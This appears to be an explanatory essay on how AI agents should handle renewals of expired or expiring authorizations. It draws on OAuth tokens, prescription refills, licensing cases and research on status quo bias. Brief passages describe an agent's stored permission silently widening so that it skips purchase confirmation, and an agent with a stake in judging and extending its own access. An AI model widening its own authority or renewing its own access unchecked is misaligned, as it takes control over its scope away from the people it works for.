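# Should AI agents treat renewing a past authorization as easier than granting a new one?

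## What does it mean to renew an authorization?

An AI agent is a program that acts for someone, for example by sending messages, paying bills, opening files or placing orders. It often works for weeks without anyone watching each step. Most of what it does relies on permission that a person gave earlier, and that permission eventually expires, comes up for renewal or gets old. Someone then has to decide how much the earlier permission still counts, and agents increasingly make part of that decision.

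Suppose an AI assistant works for a sales manager and has four requests to handle on a Thursday morning in October. Her blood pressure tablets run out on Saturday, and the pharmacy's app offers a refill. The assistant's access to her mailbox ends at midnight. A design program will charge her card $40 tomorrow for another month. The weekly sales report, which she asked for in April, is due to her team by noon. These requests differ in most of the ways that matter to whether the assistant should press "continue", even though someone once approved each of them and they all look like the same chore.

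### The terms

An *authorization* is permission for a stated kind of action, given by someone entitled to give it. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The principal and the authorizer can be different people. For example, the manager is the principal for the tablets, but only a prescriber can authorize them. Security engineers often use "principal" more broadly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to every entity whose authority, identity or accountability bears on an action, including sub-agents and the tools they call. The narrow sense is more useful for renewal because it identifies the person whose wishes the agent should carry out.

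Surapani and colleagues also distinguish authorization from authentication, which is proof of identity. An agent can hold a valid token (a digital credential that a service accepts) and still lack authority for a particular request. The assistant's login to the mailbox will work at 11 p.m. tonight even if the manager no longer wants anyone reading her mail.

The *scope* of an authorization is the actions, objects, amounts and period it covers. Say the manager let the assistant read and sort her inbox for six months. Sending mail is outside that scope, and so is reading or sorting it in the seventh month. *Delegation Rights* (2026) has a fuller checklist for an agent working inside someone's account: which agent, which data, for how long, which actions it may take, and which of those actions need a separate confirmation.

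A *grant* is the first decision to authorize something. A *renewal* is a decision to extend an authorization for a further period when it has ended or is about to end. Much of what people call renewal, however, involves no decision by anyone.

The weekly report rests on a *standing instruction*, one that the agent should carry out repeatedly, or at a later time, without being told again. *Standing orders*, a documentation page for the AI agent OpenClaw, gives nearly the same example ("You own the weekly report") and describes such an order as "permanent operating authority". Each order has four parts: what the agent may do, what triggers it, what needs a human's approval, and when to stop and ask. These don't include an end date, so unless the owner adds one, the report goes out every Friday until someone edits the file.

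That is a *continuation default*, where an authorization continues unless someone stops it. The design program's monthly charge has one too. The mailbox access has a *lapse default*, where an authorization ends unless someone renews it, as does a prescription with a fixed number of refills. The default determines what happens when nobody is paying attention, which is most of the time. In *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI*, Windley thinks that permissions that last until someone revokes them suit people in known roles, because we trust those people to use judgment. For agents, Windley wants authority limited by purpose, conditions and time, so that it ends once the purpose no longer applies.

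### Using, extending, reviving and widening

If the label on the manager's tablets shows one refill left, the assistant has nothing to renew. Gomez (2026), in *Refill vs Renewal*, a notice for patients of a US Army hospital, explains that a refill continues a prescription the doctor has already authorized, and the patient can request it without contacting the clinic. Once the refills are gone or the prescription has expired, the patient needs a renewal, which requires the provider to evaluate the patient's condition and write a new prescription. Surescripts' *RxRenewal*, a technical guide to electronic prescribing, likewise says that the pharmacy can dispense without messaging the prescriber while approved refills remain. So the assistant should first check how many refills are left. If there is one, the assistant is using an authorization still in force. Otherwise it needs a new decision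 from a clinician, although the button in the app may look the same.

In computing, replacing an expired OAuth token is even easier to mistake for renewing an authorization. OAuth is the standard by which a person lets one program into an account held with another service. The program gets an access token, which expires quickly, and often a refresh token, which it can trade for new access tokens. Watson (2026) states in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft extension to the standard, that refresh tokens neither grant nor renew authorization. The program uses them only to get new access tokens within an authorization that already exists.

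In Watson's example, a user authorizes an application for 10 days, and the server requires the application to exchange its refresh token at least every 7 days. An exchange on day 2 gives it a token that lasts another 7 days, since 8 days of authorization remain. An exchange on day 7 gives it a token that lasts only 3 days, since only 3 remain. Refreshing the token never extends the authorization past day 10. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes the same two-level arrangement for agents that run on a schedule. The owner signs a long-lived delegation with a maximum scope and a hard expiry date, and each run gets its own short-lived permission under that delegation.

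Renewing a token is harder to distinguish from renewing an authorization when the authorization has no end date. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2026) mentions servers that extend a refresh token's expiry as long as the program uses it at least once every 7 days. If the authorization itself has no separate limit, use alone keeps the access active, possibly for years, without anyone deciding that it should continue.

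*Extending* an authorization on the same terms is renewal in the ordinary sense. For example, an assistant's access ends at midnight, and the manager gives it another six months to read and sort the same inbox. "The same terms" should be read strictly. In the Surescripts system, a prescriber may answer a renewal request with "approved" only if the number of refills matches any number the pharmacy requested and nothing else has changed. A prescriber who agrees but changes the terms uses a separate reply, "approved with changes".

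*Reviving* an authorization that has lapsed is harder to classify. Suppose the mailbox access ended last month and nobody noticed until today. If the manager restores it, that could be an extension or a new grant. The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in 2021. Federal law lets small refineries seek an "extension" of a hardship exemption from fuel-blending rules, and some refineries had not sought the exemption every year since first receiving it. The Court held 6 to 3 that such a refinery could still get an extension (SCOTUSblog, *HollyFrontier Cheyenne Refining, LLC v. Renewable Fuels Association*). Justice Gorsuch's opinion, quoted in Romoser's *Oil refineries win battle over renewable-fuel exemptions* (2021), appeals to ordinary speech, in which a student can ask for an extension after the deadline has passed and a tenant can ask for one after overstaying a lease.

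That seems right about the word, but a lapse may still make a difference. Hardt requires a program whose refresh token has expired, for whatever reason, to start a new authorization flow from the beginning. Similar strictness has some merit for agents, because a gap is informative. Perhaps the manager let the access lapse on purpose, or perhaps nobody missed it, and an agent that treats revival as a late extension ignores that information. It also risks treating whatever it did during the gap as authorized, when it wasn't.

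*Widening* an authorization means granting something new. Suppose the midnight prompt reads "Renew mailbox access" and the new terms let the assistant send mail as well as read it. The manager has never approved sending, so for that part she is making a grant, even though the prompt is labeled a renewal. The same is true of a subscription that "renews" at a higher tier, or a weekly report that starts going to a customer. Under Hardt's rules, a refresh request must not include any scope that the owner didn't originally grant.

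Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, turn this into a small formal model. At the time of the grant the user fixes a ceiling $B$, the set of effects that the agent may ever bring about under that grant. If the agent's system later proposes a set of powers $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ at time $t$, the powers it actually gets are

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B.$$

Anything outside $B$ is excluded. A record of good work can bring more of $B$ into use, but it can't change $B$, which only a new grant from the user can replace. In this model, using more of an existing grant doesn't widen it. If the manager had approved both reading and sending in April, and the assistant had so far only read, sending its first message would fall under the old grant, subject to any conditions she had attached.

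When a renewal openly widens an authorization, the assistant can easily handle it by extending the old part and asking separately about the new. But authority can also widen without any prompt. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's stored preference for fast checkout can turn, over many harmless-looking exchanges, into permission to skip confirmation on a purchase. Under the paper's rule, a change may narrow the scope of a stored permission or leave it the same, but may never silently widen it.

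### What the agent does in a renewal

In some cases the agent *decides* whether to renew, because someone entitled to extend the authorization has delegated that power to it. For example, a pilot program in Utah lets an AI renew certain prescriptions. This power to renew is itself an authorization with its own scope, and it can also become outdated.

In others the agent *asks a person*. The assistant with the mailbox would naturally do this. Watson suggests that an application whose access is about to expire can prompt the user the next time they are present, or reach them another way. The pharmacy does the same when it sends a renewal request to a prescriber. Asking leaves the decision with the person but still gives the agent some influence over it. "Continue mailbox access?" and "Continue mailbox access? I last used it in July" are both accurate, but they will probably get different answers.

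An agent may also merely *carry out* something that renews by itself. The design program renews each month under the vendor's terms, without anyone making a new decision, and the assistant only lets the payment through. The report goes out in the same way. With one click, an "always allow" setting moves an agent from asking to carrying out. The agent still has a choice, since it could hold the payment and raise a question. But a complaint that it renewed something wrongly is weaker than it would be against an agent with the power to decide.

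Giving the assistant that power over the mailbox is a bad idea, because the access at stake is its own. Zhang and Zhang raise a related worry that when agents earn more authority through performance, the session that stands to gain often produces the test results and work history offered in support. An agent that judges whether its own access is still useful has much the same conflict of interest.

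### Three things "easier" can mean

People who say that renewal should be easier than a first grant may be proposing any of three things.

They may want a *lower standard*. Suppose the manager's doctor would start a new drug only when 95% sure it was right for the patient, but would renew an old one when 80% sure. That doctor accepts more mistakes on renewals than on new prescriptions, and should have a reason for doing so.

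They may want *less new evidence*. The doctor keeps the 95% standard, but the diagnosis and the patient's response to the tablets are already on file and supply most of the evidence needed. A recent blood pressure reading might supply the rest. This is the least worrying of the three proposals, but it assumes that the old evidence still applies to the present case. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives an example where that assumption fails. Someone evaluates version 17 of the software around an agent, and the agent then evolves to version 18. The evaluation is still authentic and hasn't expired, so in the paper's terms it remains valid, but it no longer applies because the system has changed. It could still have applied if it had explicitly covered changes of that kind.

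Or they may want renewal to require *approval from fewer people*. For example, the manager's IT department may have had to approve the assistant's mailbox access in April, while in October her own click is enough. This change doesn't determine how sure she should be, or what she should check, before clicking.

In practice, a renewal can be easier in one of these three ways without being easier in the others. The renewal that Gomez describes still needs a prescriber and an evaluation, so the doctor and patient still have to talk, though the doctor may well need fewer tests than at the start. An automatic charge goes through without anyone being asked or any evidence being gathered, and it's hard to say that any standard is applied at all. The usual mistake is to argue for one kind of easier renewal and conclude another. "The doctor already has her chart" is a reason to gather less new evidence,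 but not to settle for 80% or leave the doctor out. Whether renewal should be easier therefore depends on which of the three is meant.

### What the old yes rested on

How much an earlier approval is worth depends partly on its *premise*, a fact the approver relied on. If that fact changes, the reason for the approval is gone. The manager took out the design subscription because a designer on her team used the program every day. The designer left in August, so the reason for paying is gone, but the price is the same, the card still works, and nothing in the payment record shows the change. Zhang and Zhang try to make a grant's dependence on such facts explicit. In their scheme, each grant has a ceiling and a list of the kinds of change in the agent or its task that leave the grant in force. Any other change suspends the grant before the agent's next consequential action, even if that action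 is well within the ceiling.

The *last real review* is the most recent time someone examined whether the authorization was still right, rather than just extending it. Say the manager's doctor measured her blood pressure and settled the dose two years ago, and has since approved three requests from the pharmacy without seeing her or a new reading. The last real review was two years ago, even if the latest approval was only six months ago, and an assistant assessing how current the doctor's judgment is should count from the review. The prescription may not show that date, because when a prescriber approves a renewal through Surescripts, the "written date" moves forward to the day of the approval, whether or not anyone examined the patient.

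## What does a past approval show about the present case?

Even if the assistant knows when someone last reviewed an authorization, it must still decide how much weight to give that review now. The usual argument for easier renewal has four premises: someone already judged the matter, experience since then is further evidence, interruption causes problems, and people plan around what they were given. The first two bear on whether the authorization is still right. The last two are reasons to continue even if the evidence is no better than it was at the start.

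### The case for easier renewal

A previous judgment saves work only if the earlier reviewer looked at what matters now. In 1930 the US government licensed Rock Island Dam, on the Columbia River, for fifty years. The dam had ladders for adult salmon swimming upstream but nothing comparable for young fish heading to the sea, many of which died in the turbines or gave up the journey. In 1981 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) gave the operator another forty years without a hearing. The official in charge left the fish to a separate proceeding and thought an environmental study unnecessary because nothing about the dam would change. Judge Anderson (1984), in *Confederated Tribes and Bands of Yakima Indian Nation v. FERC*, set the new license aside. Anderson reasoned that relicensing commits the river for another forty years, so before issuing the license FERC had to ask everything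 it would ask about a new dam. The 1930 approval couldn't help much with questions that the law didn't require until decades later.

Experience since the first approval is a better argument for renewal, because nobody had it when the approval was granted. When a rival company applied for the license of Cowles Broadcasting's television station in Daytona Beach, Florida, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) renewed Cowles's license, partly because nothing guaranteed that the rival's proposed service would match what Cowles had already delivered. Judge Wilkey (1982), in *Central Florida Enterprises Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, upheld the decision and repeated the court's earlier remark that past performance is "perhaps the best evidence" of future performance. Under the FCC's policy, a superior record earned a strong preference, a "substantial" record earned a weaker one,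 and a minimal record earned none.

That seems like the right kind of rule, but someone has to judge how good the record is. Wilkey listed fourteen expressions that the parties had used to describe Cowles's service, among them "above mediocre", "not far above average" and "unexceptional", and asked what each one compared the service to. A record also covers only the current license holder. Nobody had seen what the rival would have done with the channel, so even a fair assessment of Cowles couldn't settle who would serve Daytona Beach better.

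In 1789, Jefferson proposed in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied five months later, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, with the classic argument about the harm of interruption. He argued that unless legislators always passed new laws in time, most property rights would lapse, and people who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. The sales manager faces a smaller interruption on Saturday, when her tablets run out whether or not the doctor has had time to see her.

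But a short extension is enough to avoid the harm of a gap. FERC had given Rock Island one-year licenses on the old terms in 1980 and 1981 while it considered the application. Anderson pointed out that FERC could have kept doing so until the fish studies were finished, so avoiding a gap required only another year or two, not another forty. A short extension also gives an operator that wants a long license a reason to hand over its data quickly. Once it has the long license, it may prefer to stall.

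People's plans are harder to protect with a short extension, because plans look further ahead. The FCC thought that stations would invest in good service only if good service made renewal likely. Madison expected that laws with an expiry date would lower the value of property and discourage steady work. These problems are real, but they don't mean that the person who made the plans should get the renewal. Oxford University Press' *Substantive fairness*, a set of notes on English cases, describes a London council that promised a family permanent housing within 18 months because it had advice that the law required this. The House of Lords then held that the law didn't require it. The Court of Appeal decided in 2001 that the family had a legitimate expectation, which the council had to consider but didn't have to fulfil.

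Reliance on an authorization also grows with every renewal, whether or not the authorization was a good one. If agents gave that reliance full weight, the oldest mistakes would be the hardest to correct. It also matters who is relying on the authorization. Wilkey accepted a preference for incumbents only insofar as it served viewers and listeners, and wanted the FCC to drop it wherever refusing a renewal would not harm them. By the same reasoning, colleagues who depend on the manager's weekly report deserve some warning before it stops. The design program's vendor has a much weaker claim, because it has only been counting on her $40.

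### Three positions

One position is that renewals should face a *lower standard*. American broadcasting law came close to this. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the FCC's view that spreading ownership among many companies matters less when renewing a license than when first granting one. This view helped Cowles. The FCC conceded that its rival had a clear advantage on ownership and a slight one on the owners' involvement in management, and that Cowles had broken a rule about its main studio. It renewed the license anyway, in what it called a "close and difficult case". Between two newcomers, the same factors might well have favored the rival. Beyond the evidence, the FCC also wanted to reward investment and avoid a haphazard restructuring of the industry, and both aims favor an incumbent even when a challenger would probably do equally well. A bill that failed in 1969 would have gone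 further, barring the FCC from considering rivals unless it first found renewal to be against the public interest.

A little arithmetic shows what a lower standard needs in its support. Let $p$ be the probability that an authorization is appropriate, $a$ the cost of allowing an inappropriate one and $b$ the cost of refusing an appropriate one. Allowing it is the better bet when $pb > (1-p)a$, which means when

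$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

A doctor who wants to be 95% sure a drug is right before starting it is treating a wrong prescription as 19 times as bad as withholding a right one. If the doctor accepts 80% for renewals, and a wrong prescription is still just as harmful, the doctor must think a wrong prescription is only 4 times as bad as stopping a right one. Stopping the right drug would then have to be almost five times as bad as never starting it. That may be true of a drug with dangerous withdrawal effects, but it's hard to believe of most subscriptions and mailbox permissions. When a short extension is easy to grant, it also lowers $b$, the harm of refusing a justified renewal, by preventing a gap in access.

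The second position keeps the *same standard but asks for less new evidence*. Current European rules on pesticides at least hold the standard fixed. A first approval of an active substance lasts up to ten years and a renewal up to fifteen, and the manufacturer must apply again before the period ends, according to Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances*. Regulators can't grant or renew an approval unless the evidence sufficiently shows that the substance is safe. A regulator can keep the same standard and still give credit for old evidence. Anderson, who demanded the same inquiry for an old dam as for a new one, was happy for FERC to rely on the studies already under way at Rock Island and four other dams, but FERC made the mistake of issuing the license before the results were in.

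Defenders of *no carry-over* want each renewal decided as if it had never been approved before. Sunset clauses work roughly this way, by ending a law or agency on a fixed date unless legislators re-enact it. So does zero-based budgeting, which requires a department to justify its whole budget each time, not just the increase over last year. Jefferson gave the most radical defense. He argued that a generation can bind only itself, so a law loses its force once most of the people who consented to it have died. Using a mortality table, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He called enforcing a law for longer than that "an act of force and not of right".

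That argument applies whether or not the law is a good one, so a good record does not answer it. The closest parallel for an agent is an approver who has left the company, because the successor never agreed to the arrangement, however well it has worked.

Jefferson also expected the objection that the living can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that repeal isn't equivalent to expiry, because factions, bribery and the difficulty of assembling a majority all obstruct repeal. Madison thought silence had to count as agreement, since otherwise everyone who came of age would have to consent separately to every existing law. Madison's argument is stronger than Jefferson's for nations, but it applies poorly to an assistant. An assistant can ask its one principal in a few seconds, and she may be silent only because she has forgotten that the permission exists.

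Taken literally, though, deciding afresh would mean discarding useful information. Fifty years of fish deaths were among the most useful facts known about Rock Island Dam. The sensible version of no carry-over ignores the old approval but keeps all the old facts. It then differs from the second position only in whether the approval itself counts as evidence for a later reviewer.

### How much an approval is worth

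Suppose that 60% of first requests for some kind of permission are appropriate. A careful reviewer approves 95% of the appropriate ones and 10% of the others. Out of 100 requests, that reviewer approves 57 good ones and 4 bad ones, so the probability that an approved case is appropriate is

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.95}{0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.57}{0.61} \approx 0.93.$$

Now suppose circumstances change, so that appropriate cases become inappropriate at a steady rate of 10% a year. After $t$ years, the probability that an approved case is still appropriate is about $0.93\,e^{-0.1t}$. It falls to 0.85 after one year and drops below 0.60 after about four and a half. From then on, a case that a careful reviewer once approved is less likely to be appropriate than a new, unreviewed request, which at least comes from someone who wants the thing now.

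A second, lax reviewer approves 95% of good cases and 90% of bad ones. This reviewer's approval raises the probability that a case is good only from 0.60 to 0.61, and that gain is gone eleven weeks later.

| Years since the review | Careful reviewer | Lax reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On the same numbers, whether a renewal needs less new evidence than a first request depends on how careful the earlier reviewer was. The strength of a piece of evidence can be measured by how many times more often it turns up in good cases than in bad ones. The careful reviewer's approval has a strength of 95% divided by 10%, or 9.5, which is enough to bring a first request up to 0.93. Two years after a careful approval, new evidence with a strength of about 4.4 is enough to get back to 0.93. Two years after a lax approval, it takes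 about 14, so a renewal held to the same standard needs more new evidence than a first request. An agent that can't tell which kind of reviewer gave the approval therefore doesn't know whether the renewal should be easier or harder.

The model is greatly simplified. In it, bad cases never become good again and drift is steady, although premises often fail all at once, as when the manager's designer left in August. The 10% is also arbitrary, and the real rate for blood pressure tablets surely differs from the rate for mailbox access.

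The biggest omission is what has happened since the approval. Suppose that half of the cases that are inappropriate by the end of the first year would have drawn a complaint by then, and that appropriate cases never draw one. A year without complaints then raises the probability from 0.85 to 0.92, which reverses most of the decline over that year. If only one inappropriate case in a hundred would have drawn a complaint, a year without complaints leaves the probability at 0.85.

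### Chains of renewals

Someone who renews everything without looking approves every good case and every bad one. Their approval has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it is no evidence that a case is good, however many times it is repeated. A chain of these renewals provides no more evidence than the last real review, and that evidence grows more out of date.

In the example of the manager's tablets, an assistant that counts from the doctor's latest approval, six months ago, would put the probability that the prescription is still right at 0.89 under the model. If it counts from the examination two years ago, the probability is 0.77. The chain of approvals is misleading because the original decision and the three approvals since look like four checks, when only one took place.

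Real renewals are seldom quite so empty. A doctor who approves a pharmacy's request without seeing the patient might still stop if the chart showed a recent hospital stay, so the approval is a weak review, with a strength a little above 1. One way to judge how weak a review is is to check how often the reviewer refuses. Wilkey did this for television licenses and found that no incumbent had ever lost its license to a challenger in a comparative hearing. A reviewer who has never refused may have seen only good cases, but that is hard to believe here, because rivals had picked out these stations as vulnerable.

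### When a good record misleads

A clean record is evidence only against problems that would probably have shown up in it, and rare harms often wouldn't have. If a permission leads to a serious loss once in every 1,000 uses, an agent has a 90% chance of getting through its first 100 uses without one. A clean record is nearly as likely in that case as it would be if the permission were perfectly safe, so it is almost no evidence against a risk that small. It is decent evidence against a loss that happens once in every 20 uses, since an agent would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 uses without one.

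Other harms happen often but go unreported. The FCC counted the absence of complaints in Cowles's favor, along with testimony from seven community leaders and three public officials. The testimony is the better evidence, because viewers are unlikely to complain about a local program that a station never made. Likewise, if the assistant files some customers' messages where the manager won't see them, she can't object, and the customers may go elsewhere without complaining.

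Losses that build slowly pose a different problem, because no single period looks bad enough to prompt a question. Pesticides are a current example. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to make the approval of most active substances open-ended, with no scheduled renewal. Its *Simplification Omnibus Package* (2025) argues that authorities spend significant resources on systematic renewals "without corresponding improvements in safety outcomes". The member states opposed unlimited approvals in September 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Staaten gegen unbefristete Zulassung von Pestiziden* (2026). The text they agreed would still prolong many approvals by several years, according to Moreau's *«La parole des scientifiques est bafouée»* (2026). Members of the European Parliament struggled to find a compromise and put off a key vote in November, according to Sandin's *Bekämpningsmedel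 på obestämd tid* (2026).

Supporters of the change want fewer scheduled reviews partly because the EU's food safety authority has a backlog. A group of 573 researchers and experts asked Parliament to pause the reform, pointing out that the authority itself thought a modest increase in its resources would speed up its work considerably (Økologisk Nu, *573 researchers and experts warn*, 2026). The authority's director said it needed about 50 more staff for three years. If that's right, the backlog is a poor reason to give up the reviews.

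Most of the evidence on whether renewal reviews find problems comes from a campaign group, PAN Europe. Its *Food and feed safety simplification omnibus* (2026) credits the renewal process with removing 54 substances since 2011, including the insecticide chlorpyrifos, which harms the brain, and neonicotinoids, which are toxic to bees. More than half of the 54 were not on the official list of more hazardous substances (PAN Europe gives the number as 31 in one place and 35 in another). So a rule that reviewed only substances already under suspicion would have missed most of the 54, at least at first.

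Unscheduled reviews can also catch such substances. One of the 54 lost its approval after an unscheduled review under the present rules, and under the proposal the Commission could still order one when new science raised a concern. But at present, a manufacturer seeking renewal must submit evidence that its product is safe or lose the approval. With open-ended approval, the product would stay on sale until a public authority found grounds for suspicion, which tends to happen late when harms are slow to appear or go unreported.

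## Do status quo bias and omission bias favour renewal?

Two human tendencies make officials less likely to act against a pesticide whose approval has no end date. *Status quo bias* is preferring the current state because it is the current state, and *omission bias* is judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. They are easy to mistake for a single bias here because they have the same effect, but they conflict when the sales manager's tablets are about to run out. Status quo bias then favors renewing the prescription, while omission bias favors letting it lapse.

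### Preferring what is already there

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, most of them first-year MBAs, a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. In one, the student inherits a large sum from a great-uncle and chooses among four investments. Other students read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four and that moving it would cost next to nothing. When the inheritance was not yet invested, 32% chose municipal bonds. The share was 47% when much of the money was already in those bonds, and 21% when it was in another investment.

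The groups were small (only 19 students started with the bonds), but Samuelson and Zeckhauser also fitted a line to the answers to all six questions of this kind. Let $N$ be the share of people who choose an option when nothing is in place. The share who choose it when it is the status quo, $S$, and the share who choose it when something else is, $A$, are roughly

$$S = 0.17 + 0.83N, \qquad A = 0.83N.$$

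If people choosing afresh would split evenly between two options, making one of them the status quo therefore raises its share to 59%. The increase, $S - N$, is $0.17(1-N)$, so it is largest for options that few people would choose afresh. If something similar holds for authorizations, those that few people would grant today benefit most from already being in place.

Another of their experiments is closer to a renewal after circumstances have changed. Students ran an imaginary airline and leased planes for each of two years, and could change the fleet between years at no cost. Given a good forecast for the first year, 87% chose the large fleet. Among students who had planned for a bad first year and then got the good forecast for the second, only 66% chose a large one. Their earlier choice still influenced them, although the reason for it had gone. But two of the four versions of this experiment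 found no significant bias, so the effect wasn't reliable.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real choices, including which health plans Harvard's staff chose. The long-established Blue Cross plan attracted between 6% and 25% of people who had enrolled in 1985 or 1986, depending on their age. Among people of the same ages who had enrolled before 1980, 27% to 50% were in it. Fewer than 4% of staff changed plans between 1986 and 1987. Some of this loyalty may have been reasonable, because Blue Cross let patients choose their own doctor, and long-standing patients could lose theirs by switching. When a cheaper Blue Cross plan appeared, 466 people moved to it within a year.

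Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated two of the original questions with 311 Americans and four of them with another 316. They found the bias again for the investments, a choice of job and a road-safety budget, but hardly at all for the color of a car on order. They explain that a buyer can change the color without risk just by telling the dealer, whereas in the other questions participants could imagine expense or trouble that the wording didn't rule out. If that's right, the original experiments partly measured participants' sensible guesses about the trouble of changing.

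### Preferring not to act

The standard test for omission bias is a choice about vaccination. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes a 1990 experiment in which Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine prevents the disease, but its side effects kill some children, and the experimenters varied that number from 0 to 10 in 10,000. Anyone who cares only about the child's survival should accept the vaccine at any risk below 10 in 10,000. A parent who refuses it at a risk of 5 in 10,000 accepts twice the chance of the child's death to avoid causing it, and many people in experiments of this kind do refuse.

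People's answers to hypothetical questions also have some connection with what they do. *Nudging Immunity* summarizes work in which DiBonaventura and Chapman described an illness with a 10% chance of infection and a vaccine that could itself cause the illness. A substantial share of adults refused the vaccine even when its risk was 9% or less, and those with a stronger omission bias were also less likely to take a free flu shot. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one successful replication of a related 1991 experiment. The replication's 313 participants judged harm through action to be more immoral than harm through inaction.

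Omission bias is more disputed than status quo bias. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether the vaccine studies show either an omission or a bias. Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, discuss reports of a bias toward action, and a suggestion that some people in these experiments prefer whatever is normal. A preference for what is normal would favor renewing a prescription that someone has taken for years, even though renewing it is an act rather than an omission.

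### How the defaults separate the two biases

Samuelson and Zeckhauser define choosing the status quo as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". In their investment question, a student who leaves the portfolio alone does both, so the answers can't show whether students liked what they had or disliked acting. Ritov and Baron separated doing nothing from keeping the status quo in a 1992 experiment, and Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, mention the resulting suggestion that omission bias explains some findings credited to status quo bias. Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, later varied the value of the status quo independently of whether acting or not acting led to the worse outcome. People always judged acts that led to the worse outcome more harshly than omissions that did. When the outcome was the better one, that difference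 shrank or reversed.

The manager's four requests also pull the two apart, because they have different defaults.

| Request | If nobody acts | Status quo bias favors | Omission bias favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure tablets | They run out on Saturday | Renewing | Letting them run out |
| Mailbox access | It ends at midnight | Renewing | Letting it end |
| Design program | It charges another $40 | Continuing | Continuing |
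| Weekly report | The instruction stays in force | Continuing | Continuing, for the manager; unclear for the assistant |

Omission bias is hard to apply to the weekly report because both the manager and the assistant could act. The manager would have to edit the instruction to stop the report, so omission bias makes her leave the instruction alone. The assistant has to write and send the report every week, so doing nothing could mean not sending it.

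With the tablets and the mailbox, the outcome depends on which bias is stronger, and the experiments don't settle that. Doctors are often slow to stop drugs that a patient already takes, so status quo bias may be stronger in the case of the tablets. With the design program, the two biases don't conflict. Whoever chooses the default decides which outcome omission bias will favor, so if a vendor makes continuation the default, both biases favor renewal.

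### When favoring the status quo is reasonable

Bostrom and Ord reserve the name "status quo bias" for an inappropriate preference, but many preferences for the status quo are appropriate. The most obvious reason is that switching takes effort. If another design program would save $10 a month but the team would need a week to learn it, the savings would take a long time to make up for that week. Uncertainty can also make it reasonable to keep the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe shoppers who can find out how good a brand is only by using it. Someone whose first brand proves reliable may sensibly stay with it, even though another might have been better.

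They also point out that when a decision takes a lot of analysis, it can be best to do the analysis once and then keep the choice, "barring significant changes in the relevant circumstances". Even people who have forgotten their reasons might fairly presume that they had good ones.

That presumption is often too generous. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite a survey of members of a large US retirement plan for teachers, who had each divided their contributions between bonds and stocks. Only one in three thought the original split had been an informed choice, and one in four called it a guess. Yet just 28% had ever changed the split, although changing it was free and almost all members knew they could. Leaving a guess unchanged, even for twelve years, does not make it an informed choice.

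The argument that rethinking a decision takes effort is also weaker for an AI agent. An assistant can reread everything on file about the mailbox access in seconds, so it has little excuse for relying on a past conclusion when the reasons for it are available. Consulting the manager still takes up the manager's attention, and facts that nobody has recorded are still hard to obtain.

Other people's plans can justify continuing for a while, but money already spent can't, unless it bought something that is still useful. If the manager keeps the design program because she has paid for it since spring, she is like Samuelson and Zeckhauser's concertgoer, who attends every concert in a prepaid series but wouldn't have gone if the tickets had been free.

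### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord proposed the *reversal test* to tell a reasonable preference for the status quo from a biased one. Their example was human intelligence. Many people think that raising it by safe genetic engineering would have bad consequences overall, and most of them think that lowering it would be bad too. Holding both views implies that the current level is, at least locally, the best one. A quantity that can take a wide range of values has few such points, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the current value were one of them. Under the test, people who reject changes in both directions must explain this coincidence. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

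The test applies to one part of the mailbox renewal. Suppose the assistant can search the last 12 months of mail, and the manager intends to renew on the same terms. She thinks 24 months would expose too much and 6 months would be too little, so she should be able to explain why 12 is right. A good reason would be that her customers' contracts run for a year and she needs last year's discussion when they come up for renewal. If her only reason is that 12 months was the setting when she installed the assistant, she should reconsider the number before renewing.

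Bostrom and Ord also accept other answers, such as that the harm from making the change might outweigh the benefit, or that the change might carry a small chance of a large loss. But people have to estimate these harms and risks by intuition, and status quo bias can affect their estimates. The *double reversal test* is meant to avoid this problem by having us imagine that something outside our control moves the quantity first.

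Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water supply threatens to lower everyone's intelligence slightly, and that a permanent gene therapy can offset the damage. Using the therapy seems clearly right. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent that. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the higher level is good at that point, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been good without any poison.

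For the mailbox, suppose a software fault adds six months to whatever limit the manager sets, so the assistant can search 18 months of mail instead of 12. She lowers the setting to 6, which brings the real figure back to 12. Later the vendor announces a fix, which will leave the assistant with only 6 months unless she raises the setting again. If she decides that 6 months would be enough, it was probably enough all along, and she should renew with the shorter limit. If she would want the other six months back, her preference for 12 has passed the test.

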